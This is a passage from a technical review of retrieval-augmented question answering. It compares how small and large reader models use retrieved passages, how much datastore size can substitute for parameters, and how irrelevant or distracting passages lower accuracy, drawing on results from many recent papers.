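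Compression probably explains less. Mazuryk and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B, an older model, scored 56.5% at 4 bits and 60.9% at 16 bits when it received only the correct passage. In *Little Brains, Big Feats* (2026), which tested retrieval on Russian questions, a 4-bit Qwen2.5-7B with passages scored 0.64 for correctness, while GPT-5 mini without passages scored 0.47. Ordinary retrieval also lowered the accuracy of Pandey's uncompressed Llama model from 24.0% to between 16.5% and 17.5%, so compression cannot be the only cause.

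For HotpotQA, a missing second passage could account for much of the gap. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Evidence Interfaces Shape How Retrieval-Augmented Readers Use Support*, gave a trained 14-billion-parameter reader the five highest-ranked passages for each question. On the 52 HotpotQA questions where a needed passage was missing, the reader's F1 was 39.0%. When they replaced distractors with the missing evidence, its F1 rose to 80.4%.

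Li and colleagues' results also show that when the text clearly stated the answer, most of the benefit of a larger reader appeared by 1.5 billion parameters. With the article, Qwen2.5 scored 70.9% on the open-ended test with 0.5 billion parameters, 85.5% with 1.5 billion and 90.9% with 72 billion. These scores were 66, 79 and 77 points higher, respectively, than without the article.

The choice of retriever mattered more than Pandey's conclusion suggests. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 30.9% with no article and 94.8% with the source article. With the top three articles from that day's news, it scored 93.5% when BM25 chose them and 77.7% when DPR, an embedding-based retriever, chose them.

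### Training small readers to use passages

Pandey recommends training small models to answer from retrieved text. Recent work shows that this can raise scores a lot, though not on every test. The first three rows of the table give F1 scores with only the supporting text as input. The next two give ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the accepted one. The last three give exact match.

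| Experiment | Reader | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | HotpotQA | 73.8% | 79.6% |
| Liao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 68.9% | 84.4% |
| Liao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | MuSiQue | 55.7% | 74.7% |
| *Improving Answer Extraction* | SmolLM2-135M | Questions with context | 17.9% | 52.6% |
| *Improving Answer Extraction* | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Questions with context | 55.5% | 64.9% |
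| Subramanian and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | PopQA | 48.6% | 81.8% |
| Subramanian and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | Natural Questions | 35.7% | 48.3% |
| Subramanian and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | TriviaQA | 36.7% | 33.1% |

In *Improving Answer Extraction in Context-based Question Answering Systems Using LLMs* (2026), the weaker model gained most from training. SmolLM2, with 135 million parameters, scored 38 points below Qwen2.5-1.5B before training and 12 points below it afterwards. Part of such an improvement may come from learning the expected form of an answer, since format alone can sharply lower a small model's score. In *Models for minimalist RAG*, Subramanian, Gungor and Elango (2026) tested Phi-1.5, a model with about 1.3 billion parameters, which scored 68.3% on PopQA and 0% on Natural Questions. They attribute such zeros to failures to follow instructions and to strict exact-match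 scoring.

Liao and colleagues trained each reader on 4,000 examples by adjusting a small set of added parameters, then checked that the readers were using the evidence. A trained Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters reached an F1 of 77.3% on HotpotQA when given only the supporting sentences, and 25.9% without them.

That 3B reader was only about two points behind the trained 14B reader on both HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, another test that combines facts from several passages. On MuSiQue, whose questions link simpler ones into longer chains, it was nine points behind. The two models come from different families, so size may not be the only cause of these gaps.

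Subramanian and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model with 1 billion parameters, rewarding answers that resembled the accepted ones. The trained model did better than the original on PopQA and Natural Questions but worse on TriviaQA and on a test that requires several passages. They then tested both models in a complete retrieval system, with Claude Sonnet 4 grading the answers from 0 to 1. Training raised the answers' faithfulness to the passages from 0.639 to 0.681 but lowered their correctness from 0.636 to 0.541.

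Much more training may help even very small models. In *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) trained models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters on 3.1 million retrieval examples. For each example, a larger model wrote a question that a chosen text could answer, and a search added other texts as possible distractors. The small models learned to analyze the question, judge which sources were useful, draft an answer and support it with quotations, or decline when the sources were insufficient. Langlais and colleagues report that both models beat other models below 4 billion parameters on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and were competitive with Qwen2.5-7B. Pandey had suggested that retrieval needs a model of at least about 1 billion parameters to work at all, because SmolLM2 failed completely at 360 million, but the 350-million-parameter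 model did well after suitable training.

Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, reward a reader directly for relying on the right passage. During training, they compare how probable the reader's answer *y* is with all the documents *D* and without the most important supporting document *d\**:

*E*(*y*) = log *P*(*y* | question, *D*) − log *P*(*y* | question, *D* without *d\**)

A large *E* means the answer depends heavily on that document. The reward is *E* divided by the square root of the answer's length, or zero if *E* is below a threshold. Since a reader could faithfully copy a wrong answer, one version rescales this reward and multiplies it by a correctness score. Tan and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models from 2025, with 8 and 30 billion parameters. On a test that uses placeholders to keep the models from answering from memory, the new reward raised accuracy by more than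 3 points over comparable training without it.

Another option is to give the small model less to read. *Noēsis* (2026) accepts Pandey's account of the problem and, when factual accuracy is critical, supplies a precomputed answer that the model only has to repeat.

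## Model size against amount of text: two scaling experiments

An operator can give a small reader's retriever more text to search instead of giving the reader less to read. A larger datastore is more likely to contain a passage that answers the question, and adding documents may cost less than running a larger model. Several research groups have measured how far extra text can make up for a smaller model.

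Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, trained models called RETRO to look up related passages in a database of up to 1.75 trillion tokens while predicting text. Retrieval improved prediction by about the same amount at every size from 150 million to 7 billion parameters, matching the effect of roughly ten times as many parameters. Larger models could use more passages, with the smallest improving with up to 10 and the largest with up to 40. Some of the improvement came from copying, because the database overlapped with the test texts. On Natural Questions, the largest RETRO model scored 45.5% with Wikipedia passages, and a model of similar size scored 30.4% without them.

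*Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2024) tested existing models with a datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, Llama-2 7B needed fewer than 100 billion of those tokens to beat Llama-2 13B and the newer Llama-3 8B, neither of which had retrieval. It did not overtake them on MMLU or MedQA, two sets of multiple-choice exam questions that require more reasoning. The Pythia models, the weakest tested, benefited from retrieval on factual questions but stayed close to random guessing on both exams, even with 12 billion parameters.

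More text did not always help. Llama-2 7B scored 34.6% on Natural Questions both with the full datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens and with Wikipedia alone, which is where the answers to those questions come from. On TriviaQA, the full datastore raised its score to 77%, from about 73% with Wikipedia alone.

### A scaling law for retrieval

Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, varied the size of the reader, the amount of text it was trained on and the size of the datastore. They trained readers from scratch at six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of filtered web text. The datastores held up to 20 billion tokens from the same collection, and in the main experiment the readers had not seen any of this text in training. Each datastore contained all the smaller ones. For each question, the retriever supplied its top five passages.

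The nine tests were Natural Questions, SimpleQA, the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA, and six multiple-choice tests of science and common sense. Singh and colleagues mainly measured the perplexity of the correct answer, because it changes smoothly as models grow. If a model gives probability *P* to a correct answer that is *c* characters long, the perplexity is *P*^(−1/*c*). It equals 1 when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 1 and rises as that probability falls, so lower is better.

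They fitted this formula to the results of each test:

*L* = *A n*^(−α) + *B d*^(−β) + *L*₀ − *C n*^(−δ) (*t*/10)^(−ζ) log(1 + η*r*)

Here *L* is the perplexity, and *n*, *d* and *r* are the numbers of parameters, training tokens and datastore tokens, all in billions. *t* is the number of training tokens per parameter.

The first three terms describe a reader without retrieval. The term *A n*^(−α) is the part of the perplexity that shrinks as the model grows, and *B d*^(−β) is the part that shrinks with more training text. The exponents α and β determine how fast each part shrinks. *L*₀ is the perplexity that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited training text.

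The last term is the reduction from retrieval. Its logarithm is zero when there is no datastore and grows more slowly as the datastore gets larger, at a rate that depends on η. *C* sets the scale of the reduction for a reader with 1 billion parameters and 10 training tokens per parameter, and the exponents δ and ζ adjust it for other readers. If δ is positive, larger readers gain less from the same datastore. If ζ is positive, so do readers trained on more tokens per parameter.

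On Natural Questions, δ is 0.604. Suppose one reader has ten times as many parameters as another, with the same datastore and the same number of training tokens per parameter. Its gain is then smaller by a factor of

10^(−0.604) ≈ 0.25

so it keeps about a quarter of the smaller reader's gain. A reader 100 times as large would keep about 6%.

The larger reader also has less perplexity left to remove, but this explains only part of the drop. Both α and β are about 0.36 or slightly less on this test, so ten times the parameters and ten times the training text reduce the removable perplexity to about 44% of its previous value. The gain from retrieval falls further, to 25%. Retrieval therefore removes a smaller share of the removable perplexity for the larger reader, a little over half the share it removes for the smaller one.

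In the fits, smaller readers gained more on seven of the nine tests, as did readers with less training per parameter. The exceptions for size were StrategyQA and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test.

Singh and colleagues tested the formula on results they had left out of the fit, and its average error was 6.3%. A simpler formula, which assumes that a given datastore helps every reader equally, had an average error of 7.0%. The difference is small, but the full formula did better on all nine tests. Most of the improvement came from letting the gain depend on model size rather than on the amount of training.

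The formula was least reliable for the smallest readers. When Singh and colleagues fitted it without the 30-million-parameter models, its predictions for those models were off by 33% on average, and by 54% on Natural Questions. When they used the smaller models to predict results for the 3-billion-parameter models, the predictions were off by only 5%. That supports extrapolating to modestly larger models, but the largest commercial models are far outside the tested range.

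### Why perplexity and accuracy disagree

When Singh and colleagues fitted the same formula to the error rates on the six multiple-choice tests, both δ and ζ were negative on every test. By this measure, larger readers and readers with more training gained more from retrieval. This was the opposite of the perplexity result on five of the six tests.

Both results can be true because perplexity depends only on the probability of the correct answer, while a multiple-choice score depends on whether that answer is more probable than the others. A passage on the right topic can make every option more probable without changing their ranking. The following table shows this with invented probabilities for a question with two options, each ten characters long.

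| Invented case | Correct option | Wrong option | Perplexity of correct option | Correct option's share | Reader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small reader, no passages | 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.00 | 9% | Wrong |
| Small reader, passages | 0.4% | 3.0% | 1.74 | 12% | Wrong |
| Large reader, no passages | 4.0% | 5.0% | 1.38 | 44% | Wrong |
| Large reader, passages | 6.5% | 4.5% | 1.31 | 59% | Correct |

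The passages quadruple the probability that the small reader gives to the correct option and lower its perplexity by 0.26. But the wrong option also becomes more probable, and the small reader still chooses it. The large reader's perplexity falls by only 0.07, but that is enough to change its choice from wrong to correct. If many questions were like this one, the passages would reduce perplexity more for the small reader but improve accuracy more for the large reader.

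Singh and colleagues also used the Brier loss, a measure between perplexity and accuracy. It takes each option's share of the total probability and sums the squared differences from a perfect answer, which would give the correct option 100% and the others nothing. In the invented example, passages lower this loss from 1.65 to 1.56 for the small reader and from 0.62 to 0.33 for the large one. On five of the six tests in the experiment, the Brier loss and accuracy gave the same result about which readers gained more. So the disagreement with perplexity arises once the correct answer's probability is measured against those of the wrong answers, even before the reader makes a choice.

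Accuracy matters more than perplexity to anyone who wants correct answers, so the perplexity results are weak evidence that retrieval suits small reader models best. The accuracy results agree with Shao and colleagues' finding that Pythia scored hardly above chance on exam questions, whatever passages the retriever supplied.

These results are compatible with the PopQA experiments, where stronger readers gained less accuracy from retrieval, partly because they already knew more of the answers. Readers with at most 3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens know much less, so improving their ability to use passages can easily outweigh the drop in the number of errors left for retrieval to correct.

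The accuracy results also cover only multiple-choice questions. Singh and colleagues left out Natural Questions and SimpleQA, the two tests most like ordinary factual questions, because the exact-match error rate was nearly constant on both. On these two tests, then, retrieval made the correct answer more probable but seldom led these reader models to produce it.

### How much text is enough

Small datastores produced most of the reduction in perplexity. Singh and colleagues measured each reader's gain from a datastore with one token per parameter, such as 1 billion tokens for a reader with 1 billion parameters. This gain was a median of 91% of the largest gain they observed for the same reader, using datastores up to 20 times that size. The logarithm in the formula never levels off, but a formula that does level off fitted the results equally well.

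A random sample of a billion tokens from the web will often lack the answer to a particular factual question, so much of this early gain probably comes from passages on the right topic, which make the right kind of answer more likely, rather than from passages that state the fact. Singh and colleagues read some of the retrieved passages and found that many matched the topic but lacked the necessary name or date.

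Passages that contained the fact could correct an answer. A reader dated the election of the first Australian prime minister to 1977 without passages and to 1901 with them. Its answer to the question of when anyone was last on the moon changed from "200 years ago" to 1972.

One token per parameter is therefore not a safe rule for choosing the size of a datastore. The rule would give Llama-2 7B a datastore of 7 billion tokens, but Shao and colleagues found that the model's accuracy on TriviaQA kept rising with far larger datastores.

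Singh and colleagues also calculated how much extra training would have produced the same improvement as retrieval. On Natural Questions, each datastore token helped as much as about 0.2 extra training tokens for readers trained on 1 token per parameter, 2.7 for readers trained on 10 and 13.6 for readers trained on 100. The figure rises mainly because additional training helps less and less, so matching even a small improvement takes a lot of it. These estimates are rough, and on CommonsenseQA they were above 600 at all three levels of training.

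Building a datastore also requires computation, because an embedding model has to process all of the text. The embedding model here had 8 billion parameters, more than any of the readers. Processing the largest datastore for the 30-million-parameter reader took about 12 times as much computation as training that reader. For the 3-billion-parameter reader, processing took about a quarter as much computation as training. Pairing a very small reader with a large datastore may therefore save less computation than the reader's size suggests, unless many users share the datastore.

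### Retrieving text that the model has already seen

A datastore can help a reader by supplying new information or by giving it another look at text from its training. To separate these effects, Singh and colleagues built some datastores from the readers' own training text. For the readers with 728 million to 3 billion parameters, these datastores produced 72% to 92% of the gain that datastores of unseen text did, so most of the benefit did not depend on new information. The readers could not make full use of their training text without seeing it again.

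Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, studied the same effect in much larger models. They trained five models with 6.4 to 77.8 billion parameters and let each retrieve from the collection of about 1.2 trillion tokens that had supplied its training text. The smaller models had seen only part of this collection, so some of the retrieved text was new to them.

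To check how much this mattered, Fang and colleagues gave the smallest model two datastores of equal size. It scored 59.0% on MMLU with a random sample of the collection and 58.6% with exactly the text it had seen in training. It scored 48.7% without retrieval, so retrieving from its own training text produced about 96% of the gain from the random sample.

The next table gives the MMLU results with the full collection. The last column gives Fang and colleagues' estimate of how many times more training computation a model without retrieval would need to reach the same score.

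| Parameters | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Gain in points | Share of errors removed | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 48.73% | 60.63% | 11.90 | 23% | 5.3 times |
| 12.6 billion | 60.21% | 69.43% | 9.22 | 23% | 7.2 times |
| 23.3 billion | 66.23% | 74.10% | 7.87 | 23% | 4.7 times |
| 36.8 billion | 71.07% | 77.75% | 6.68 | 23% | 4.2 times |
| 77.8 billion | 76.33% | 81.86% | 5.53 | 23% | 2.9 times |

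The gain in points fell by more than half from the smallest model to the largest, but retrieval removed 23% of the errors at every size. On this test, then, stronger readers gained less because they made fewer errors without retrieval. Some MMLU questions have faulty answer keys, and Fang and colleagues put the highest achievable score at about 94%. Retrieval closed 26% of the gap to that limit for the smallest model and 31% for the largest.

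The last column suggests a less favorable trend for large models. Fang and colleagues estimated its values by fitting a curve to the scores without retrieval and using it to find the computation needed to match each score obtained with retrieval. For the largest model, that amount is almost three times the most computation they used, so the estimate of 2.9 depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

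Little of the gain came from test questions that had leaked into the datastore. Fang and colleagues found 14.1% of the MMLU questions in their collection. When they removed every document that shared a run of 16 tokens with a question, the scores with retrieval barely changed.

Retrieval did more than supply facts. Measured as equivalent training, its benefit averaged 6.2 times on science and mathematics questions and 2.5 times on humanities questions. Fang and colleagues suggest that scientific and mathematical knowledge may be harder to learn in training, and that a longer input may also give the model more opportunity to process the question.

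### Trading documents for parameters

In *Less LLM, More Documents*, Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025) asked how many more documents a small reader needs to match a larger one. They used five Qwen3 models from 2025, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They divided a datastore of 264 million English web pages into 12 parts of about 22 million each. Every reader answered questions with one part, then two, and so on up to all 12. Each reader always received the eight best chunks, so a larger datastore could improve the quality of the chunks but not increase their number.

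Ning and colleagues tested the readers on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions (a set of questions from Google's search suggestions). For each pair of neighboring reader sizes, they found the catch-up threshold, which is the smallest number of parts the smaller reader needs to match the larger reader's score with one part, on either F1 or exact match.

| Smaller and larger reader | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
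|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | 6 parts | 10 parts | 9 parts |
| 1.7B and 4B | 3 parts | 7 parts | 4 parts |
| 4B and 8B | 2 parts | 2 parts | 3 parts |
| 8B and 14B | 2 parts | 2 parts | 1 part |

On Natural Questions, the 4B reader had an F1 of 44.2% with two parts, ahead of the 8B reader's 42.4% with one. With three parts, it also beat the 14B reader with one. The thresholds hardly changed when Ning and colleagues used a different embedding model. They also added the parts in reverse order, because the first parts may have contained more of the popular and better-written pages. Scores fell somewhat, but the thresholds stayed about the same.

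In this comparison, the larger reader always gets a single part, although it could use the additional documents too. With two parts, the 8B reader scored 45.6% and was ahead of the 4B reader again. Using more text instead of a larger reader makes sense for someone who has spare documents but cannot run a larger model.

Searching more text can be an attractive alternative to using a larger model because searching takes little computation. Ning and colleagues estimate that one search through one part of the text collection takes about 7 million arithmetic operations, while the 0.6B reader needs about 1.7 trillion to process the passages and write an answer. The estimate excludes the computation needed to build the index and the space needed to store it, both of which grow with the number of documents.

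According to the abstract, mid-sized readers tend to gain the most from a larger datastore. The scores do not support this if gain is measured in F1 points.

| Reader | Natural Questions, 1 part | Natural Questions, 12 parts | Gain | TriviaQA gain | WebQuestions gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 25.37% | 35.56% | 10.19 | 13.12 | 4.37 |
| 1.7B | 33.44% | 43.14% | 9.70 | 11.04 | 3.03 |
| 4B | 40.27% | 47.89% | 7.62 | 11.43 | 2.40 |
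| 8B | 42.42% | 48.73% | 6.31 | 10.19 | 1.80 |
| 14B | 44.26% | 50.43% | 6.17 | 8.84 | 2.01 |

On Natural Questions, the gain falls with every increase in size, from about 10 points for the smallest reader to about 6 for the largest. The smallest reader also gains the most on the other two tests.

A simpler explanation for the low thresholds of the 4B and 8B readers is that they started closer to the scores they had to match. With one part, the 4B reader was only 2 points behind the 8B reader on Natural Questions, while the 0.6B reader was 8 points behind the 1.7B reader.

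The claim about mid-sized readers does hold on TriviaQA if the gain is measured as the share of errors removed. Under exact match, going from one part to 12 removed 19% of the 0.6B reader's errors, 27% of the 4B reader's, 28% of the 8B reader's and 26% of the 14B reader's. On Natural Questions, this share also declined with size, from 10% to 8%.

Extra documents soon stop making up for a smaller reader. For most readers, adding another part brought no statistically clear improvement after the fourth or fifth. On Natural Questions, the 4B reader gained 6.2 points of F1 from the first four added parts and only 1.4 from the next seven. Even with all 12 parts, it scored lower than the 14B reader did with three. An operator with a large collection will therefore gain more from a better reader than from doubling the collection.

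### Did the larger readers use the passages better?

Adding documents helped mainly because the retrieved chunks more often contained the answer. For example, one question asked which soft drink used the slogan "Obey your thirst". With four parts, the retriever found a page that attributes the slogan to Sprite.

Ning and colleagues compared how often the readers benefited from the chunks with how often the chunks contained an accepted answer. They divided each reader's utilization rate *u*, measured whether or not the chunks held an accepted answer, by the share of questions for which at least one chunk did.

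The resulting ratio stayed nearly constant as the datastore grew. More documents gave the readers more answers to find but did not change how well the readers used what they received. The ratio also differed little between readers. On Natural Questions, it peaked near 42% for the 1.7B and 4B readers and was lower for the 14B reader.

Ning and colleagues conclude that mid-sized models can sometimes use retrieved text more efficiently than larger ones. The ratio is a poor basis for that conclusion because *u* covers only the questions a reader misses without retrieval, while the other share covers all questions. The chunks are probably less likely to contain an answer to the questions the 14B reader misses, which alone could lower its ratio.

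The five readers differed less in utilization rate than in accuracy. With one part of the datastore, *u* on Natural Questions was between 16.2% and 20.6% for all five. With that same part, the 14B reader answered 32.5% of the questions correctly under exact match and the 0.6B reader 16.7%, a difference of 15.8 points.

The utilization rates differ by at most 4.4 points, and the 14B reader surely has fewer questions that it can't answer without passages. Answers gained from the passages can therefore explain at most 4.4 points of the difference. At least 11.4 points must come from questions that the 14B reader could already answer without them.

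Most of the larger reader's advantage in this experiment therefore came from its parametric knowledge. It may also have been better at reading the passages, but this repaired few additional answers.

### How far these results reach

Parametric knowledge would probably help much less with private documents, which no reader can recall from training. Ning and colleagues warn that the training text of current models may overlap with the web pages they used, and that their results may not hold for collections a model has never seen. Singh and colleagues controlled what their readers had seen in training, but only for models with up to 3 billion parameters.

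Neither experiment included a model close to the strongest of 2026. Ning and colleagues used the base versions of Qwen3, and Singh and colleagues also used models without post-training. The experiments therefore do not show how the tradeoff between documents and parameters changes when a model reasons at length or writes its own search queries.

Both experiments also kept the retrieval method fixed, which isolates the effect of the amount of text but does not show how better passages might affect the results. Singh and colleagues used five passages of up to 900 tokens each, enough to fill a reader's entire input of 4,096 tokens. When they added the correct answer to the search query to imitate a better retriever, SimpleQA results improved modestly, and more for larger readers.

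The choice of text can matter more than the amount, as Fang and colleagues found with Llama 3.1 8B, a reader from 2024. It answered 55.4% of SimpleQA questions correctly with a widely used copy of Wikipedia from 2023, and 69.0% with a newer copy that preserved more of the tables and information boxes. Adding more than a trillion tokens from other sources to the newer copy raised accuracy to 73.7%. Replacing those tokens with the pages outside Wikipedia that SimpleQA lists as sources for its answers raised accuracy to 85.2%.

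## Irrelevant passages: do stronger readers resist them?

A larger datastore contains more useful passages, but also more distractors, which look useful but aren't. If strong readers ignored distractors, an operator with a strong reader could retrieve more passages and worry less about the quality of each.

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether models can ignore irrelevant text. When irrelevant sentences were added to school arithmetic problems, the accuracy of the models of the time fell sharply. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information helped, as did sampling several solutions and keeping the most common answer.

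That test has since become too easy. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found that reasoning models stayed highly accurate on it however long they reasoned. Models still make errors on harder tests. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated arithmetic problems with controlled distractors. The distractors affected both the models' choice of steps and their calculations.

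### Why a related passage does more harm than a random one

Before a language model writes each token, its attention mechanism scores every earlier part of the input and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Any weight on an irrelevant passage therefore leaves less for the passage with the answer. A random passage usually gets a low score, but one that shares names and a topic with the question can score almost as high as the passage with the answer.

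Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, derive the weight on the correct passage as

weight = 1 / (1 + (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb* + *c*)

where *p* is the share of distractors that are related to the question. All the other quantities are relative to the weight on the correct passage: *a* is the weight the distractors would have if none were related, *b* is the weight they would have if all were, and *c* is the weight on the rest of the input. The weights depend exponentially on the scores, so *b* is usually far larger than *a*.

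Suppose the correct passage scores 9, a related distractor 8 and an unrelated one 1, and ignore *c*. With 100 unrelated distractors, the correct passage gets 97% of the weight. Replacing ten of them with related ones lowers that weight to 21%. Replacing the other 90 as well causes a smaller drop, to 3%.

Gao, Chen and Huang gave three models inputs of 128,000 tokens that contained the correct passage, and varied the share of related distractors. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, with repeated filler sentences as the unrelated text, the first 10% of related distractors caused 58% of the total loss in accuracy. Qwen3-Next, a newer model with 80 billion parameters, also lost accuracy fastest at the start. Removing only some of the related distractors therefore recovered little accuracy, and most of the benefit of filtering came from making the input shorter.

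Unrelated text can also do harm. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how a sentence placed before an unfinished statement changes the score a model gives to the correct next word. This table shows the changes for "Berlin" after "The capital of Germany is".

| Text placed first | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
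| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

A score change of −2.3 cuts the odds of "Berlin" to a tenth, compared with any word whose score stays the same. The sentence about France helps, probably because it shows what kind of answer should follow. It is also related to the question, so being related is not harmful in itself.

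Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the accuracy loss to a small number of attention heads. When irrelevant text came first, these heads shifted some of their attention from the question to that text and contributed less to the correct answer. Preventing about ten heads (roughly 1% of each model's total) from attending to the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average. The models in the main analysis had at most 8 billion parameters and no post-training, so stronger readers may behave differently. Pandey's results also suggest that any added text can disturb a small reader, because in models below 7 billion parameters, oracle passages were not significantly less harmful than ordinary ones.

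### The distracting effect of a passage

To measure how distracting a particular passage is, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, give a model a question and one irrelevant passage. They tell it to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not contain the answer. The distracting effect of passage *p* for question *q* is

DE(*q*, *p*) = 1 − *P*("NO-RESPONSE" | *q*, *p*)

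It is 0 if the model is certain to decline and 1 if it is certain to answer.

One of their questions asks which movie has the song "On the Road Again", and the correct answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. A distractor written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentions a popular but mistaken belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Its distracting effect was 0.97 for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, 0.31 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 0.04 for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. Falcon 3 with 3 billion parameters answered *Smokey and the Bandit II* even when it also had a passage with the correct answer.

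The measure can mislead when used to compare readers, because a model that knows the answer may give it from memory instead of declining, and this counts as distraction. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use it mainly to rank passages for the same question. The rankings agreed closely across models, so a passage that distracts one reader is likely to distract others.

They also tested whether distractors lower accuracy when the correct passage is present. A distractor was "weak" for a model if its effect was below 0.2 and "hard" if the effect was above 0.8. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions.

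| Reader | Correct passage only | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor | Points lost to the hard one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6% | 80.1% | 73.9% | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1% | 80.1% | 75.2% | 5.9 |
| Falcon 3 3B | 78.5% | 74.1% | 67.1% | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1% | 81.5% | 73.3% | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 80.9% | 75.5% | 69.4% | 11.5 |
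| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 73.7% | 8.7 |

In every family, the larger reader lost less, although the gain from 8 to 70 billion parameters was small. The table probably understates the larger readers' advantage, because each model was tested on passages that were hard for that model. The *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage, for example, is a hard distractor for the 3-billion-parameter Llama but a weak one for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. In practice, a strong reader may get fewer hard distractors, even if those it does get lower its score by several points.

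Better retrieval does not remove the problem. Irrelevant passages near the top of the search results were more distracting than those further down. Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the results, made the irrelevant passages in the top five even more distracting. A passage that looks relevant enough for a good retriever to rank it highly can mislead the reader for the same reason. Better retrievers also find the correct passage more often, so they can still improve answers overall.

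How much distractors hurt performance also depends on the question. Liao and colleagues trained one version of a 14-billion-parameter reader on inputs with distractors and another on the supporting text alone, then tested each on the kind of input it was trained on. Removing the distractors raised F1 by only 1.6 points on HotpotQA, a difference within statistical error, but by 6.2 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 16.6 on MuSiQue. Some of the gain on MuSiQue may have come from shorter inputs, because 14% of the inputs with distractors were too long for the reader and were truncated.

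### From 5 to 100 passages

Early comparisons found that adding passages affected readers very differently. In *RAGGED*, Hsia, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) gave readers between 1 and 50 retrieved passages. GPT-3.5 and two FLAN models generally improved with more passages and then leveled off. Llama 2, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku did best with fewer than five passages and got worse as more were added.

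Claude Haiku scored lower with passages than without them. The newer Llama 3 outscored Llama 2 without passages but fell behind it as passages were added. Hsia and colleagues used F1, which penalizes extra words, so wordier answers may account for some of the declines.

More recent readers resist irrelevant passages better. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three sizes of Qwen3. The 1,891 test items came from Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MS MARCO (questions from Bing searches), WixQA (customer support questions that need long answers) and SciFact-Open (scientific claims to verify).

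Cao and colleagues had each reader answer without documents and then with 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 documents. They presented the documents in the retriever's order, in the reverse of that order and in a reranker's order. They ran these tests with two retrievers and computed three measures of robustness.

The no-degradation rate is the share of runs in which the answer with documents is at least as good as the answer without them. Suppose a reader answers a question correctly without documents and then answers it 18 times with them, once for each combination of size and order. If three of those 18 answers are wrong, the rate for that question is 15/18, or 83%.

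Retrieval size robustness measures whether answers get worse as documents are added. At each size above the smallest, the reader gets a point if its answer is at least as good as at every smaller size. A reader tested with 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 documents that is wrong only with 10 gets four points out of five, or 80%.

Retrieval order robustness is 1 − 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the reader's scores across the three orders. If the reader is right in all three orders, σ is 0 and robustness is 100%. If it is right in only two, σ is 0.47 and robustness is 6%.

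All 11 readers scored above 75% on all three measures, much better than earlier experiments with deliberately misleading documents would suggest. However, high scores do not mean that the answers were good. A reader that is always wrong, with or without documents, scores 100% on all three because its answers never get worse and never vary.

Even among useful readers, those that know less have a higher no-degradation rate at the same harm rate, because they have fewer right answers to lose. When answers are either right or wrong, the no-degradation rate equals 1 − *sh*, where *s* is the reader's closed-book accuracy and *h* is its harm rate. With an *h* of 20%, a reader with an *s* of 30% has a rate of 94%, and one with an *s* of 70% has a rate of 86%. Cao and colleagues also report a combined score, which multiplies the geometric mean of the three measures by the reader's average accuracy.

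Long answers were much less stable. On a sample of 50 WixQA questions, retrieval size robustness was only about 47%. Cao and colleagues scored these answers by how much of the reference answer they covered, and the measure counts even a tiny drop in score as a failure. If the scores varied at random and never tied, the measure would average 29%. The 47% therefore partly reflects ordinary variation between one long answer and the next.

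The stronger model in a family was not always more robust. GPT-5 was usually the most robust on tests with short answers, but GPT-5-mini beat it on MS MARCO.

Claude models did better when the documents came as search tool results than when they were part of the user's message. Qwen and GPT models became less robust when they could choose whether to call the tool. GPT-5 called it in only 33% of cases, while the Claude and Gemini models called it in over 99%.

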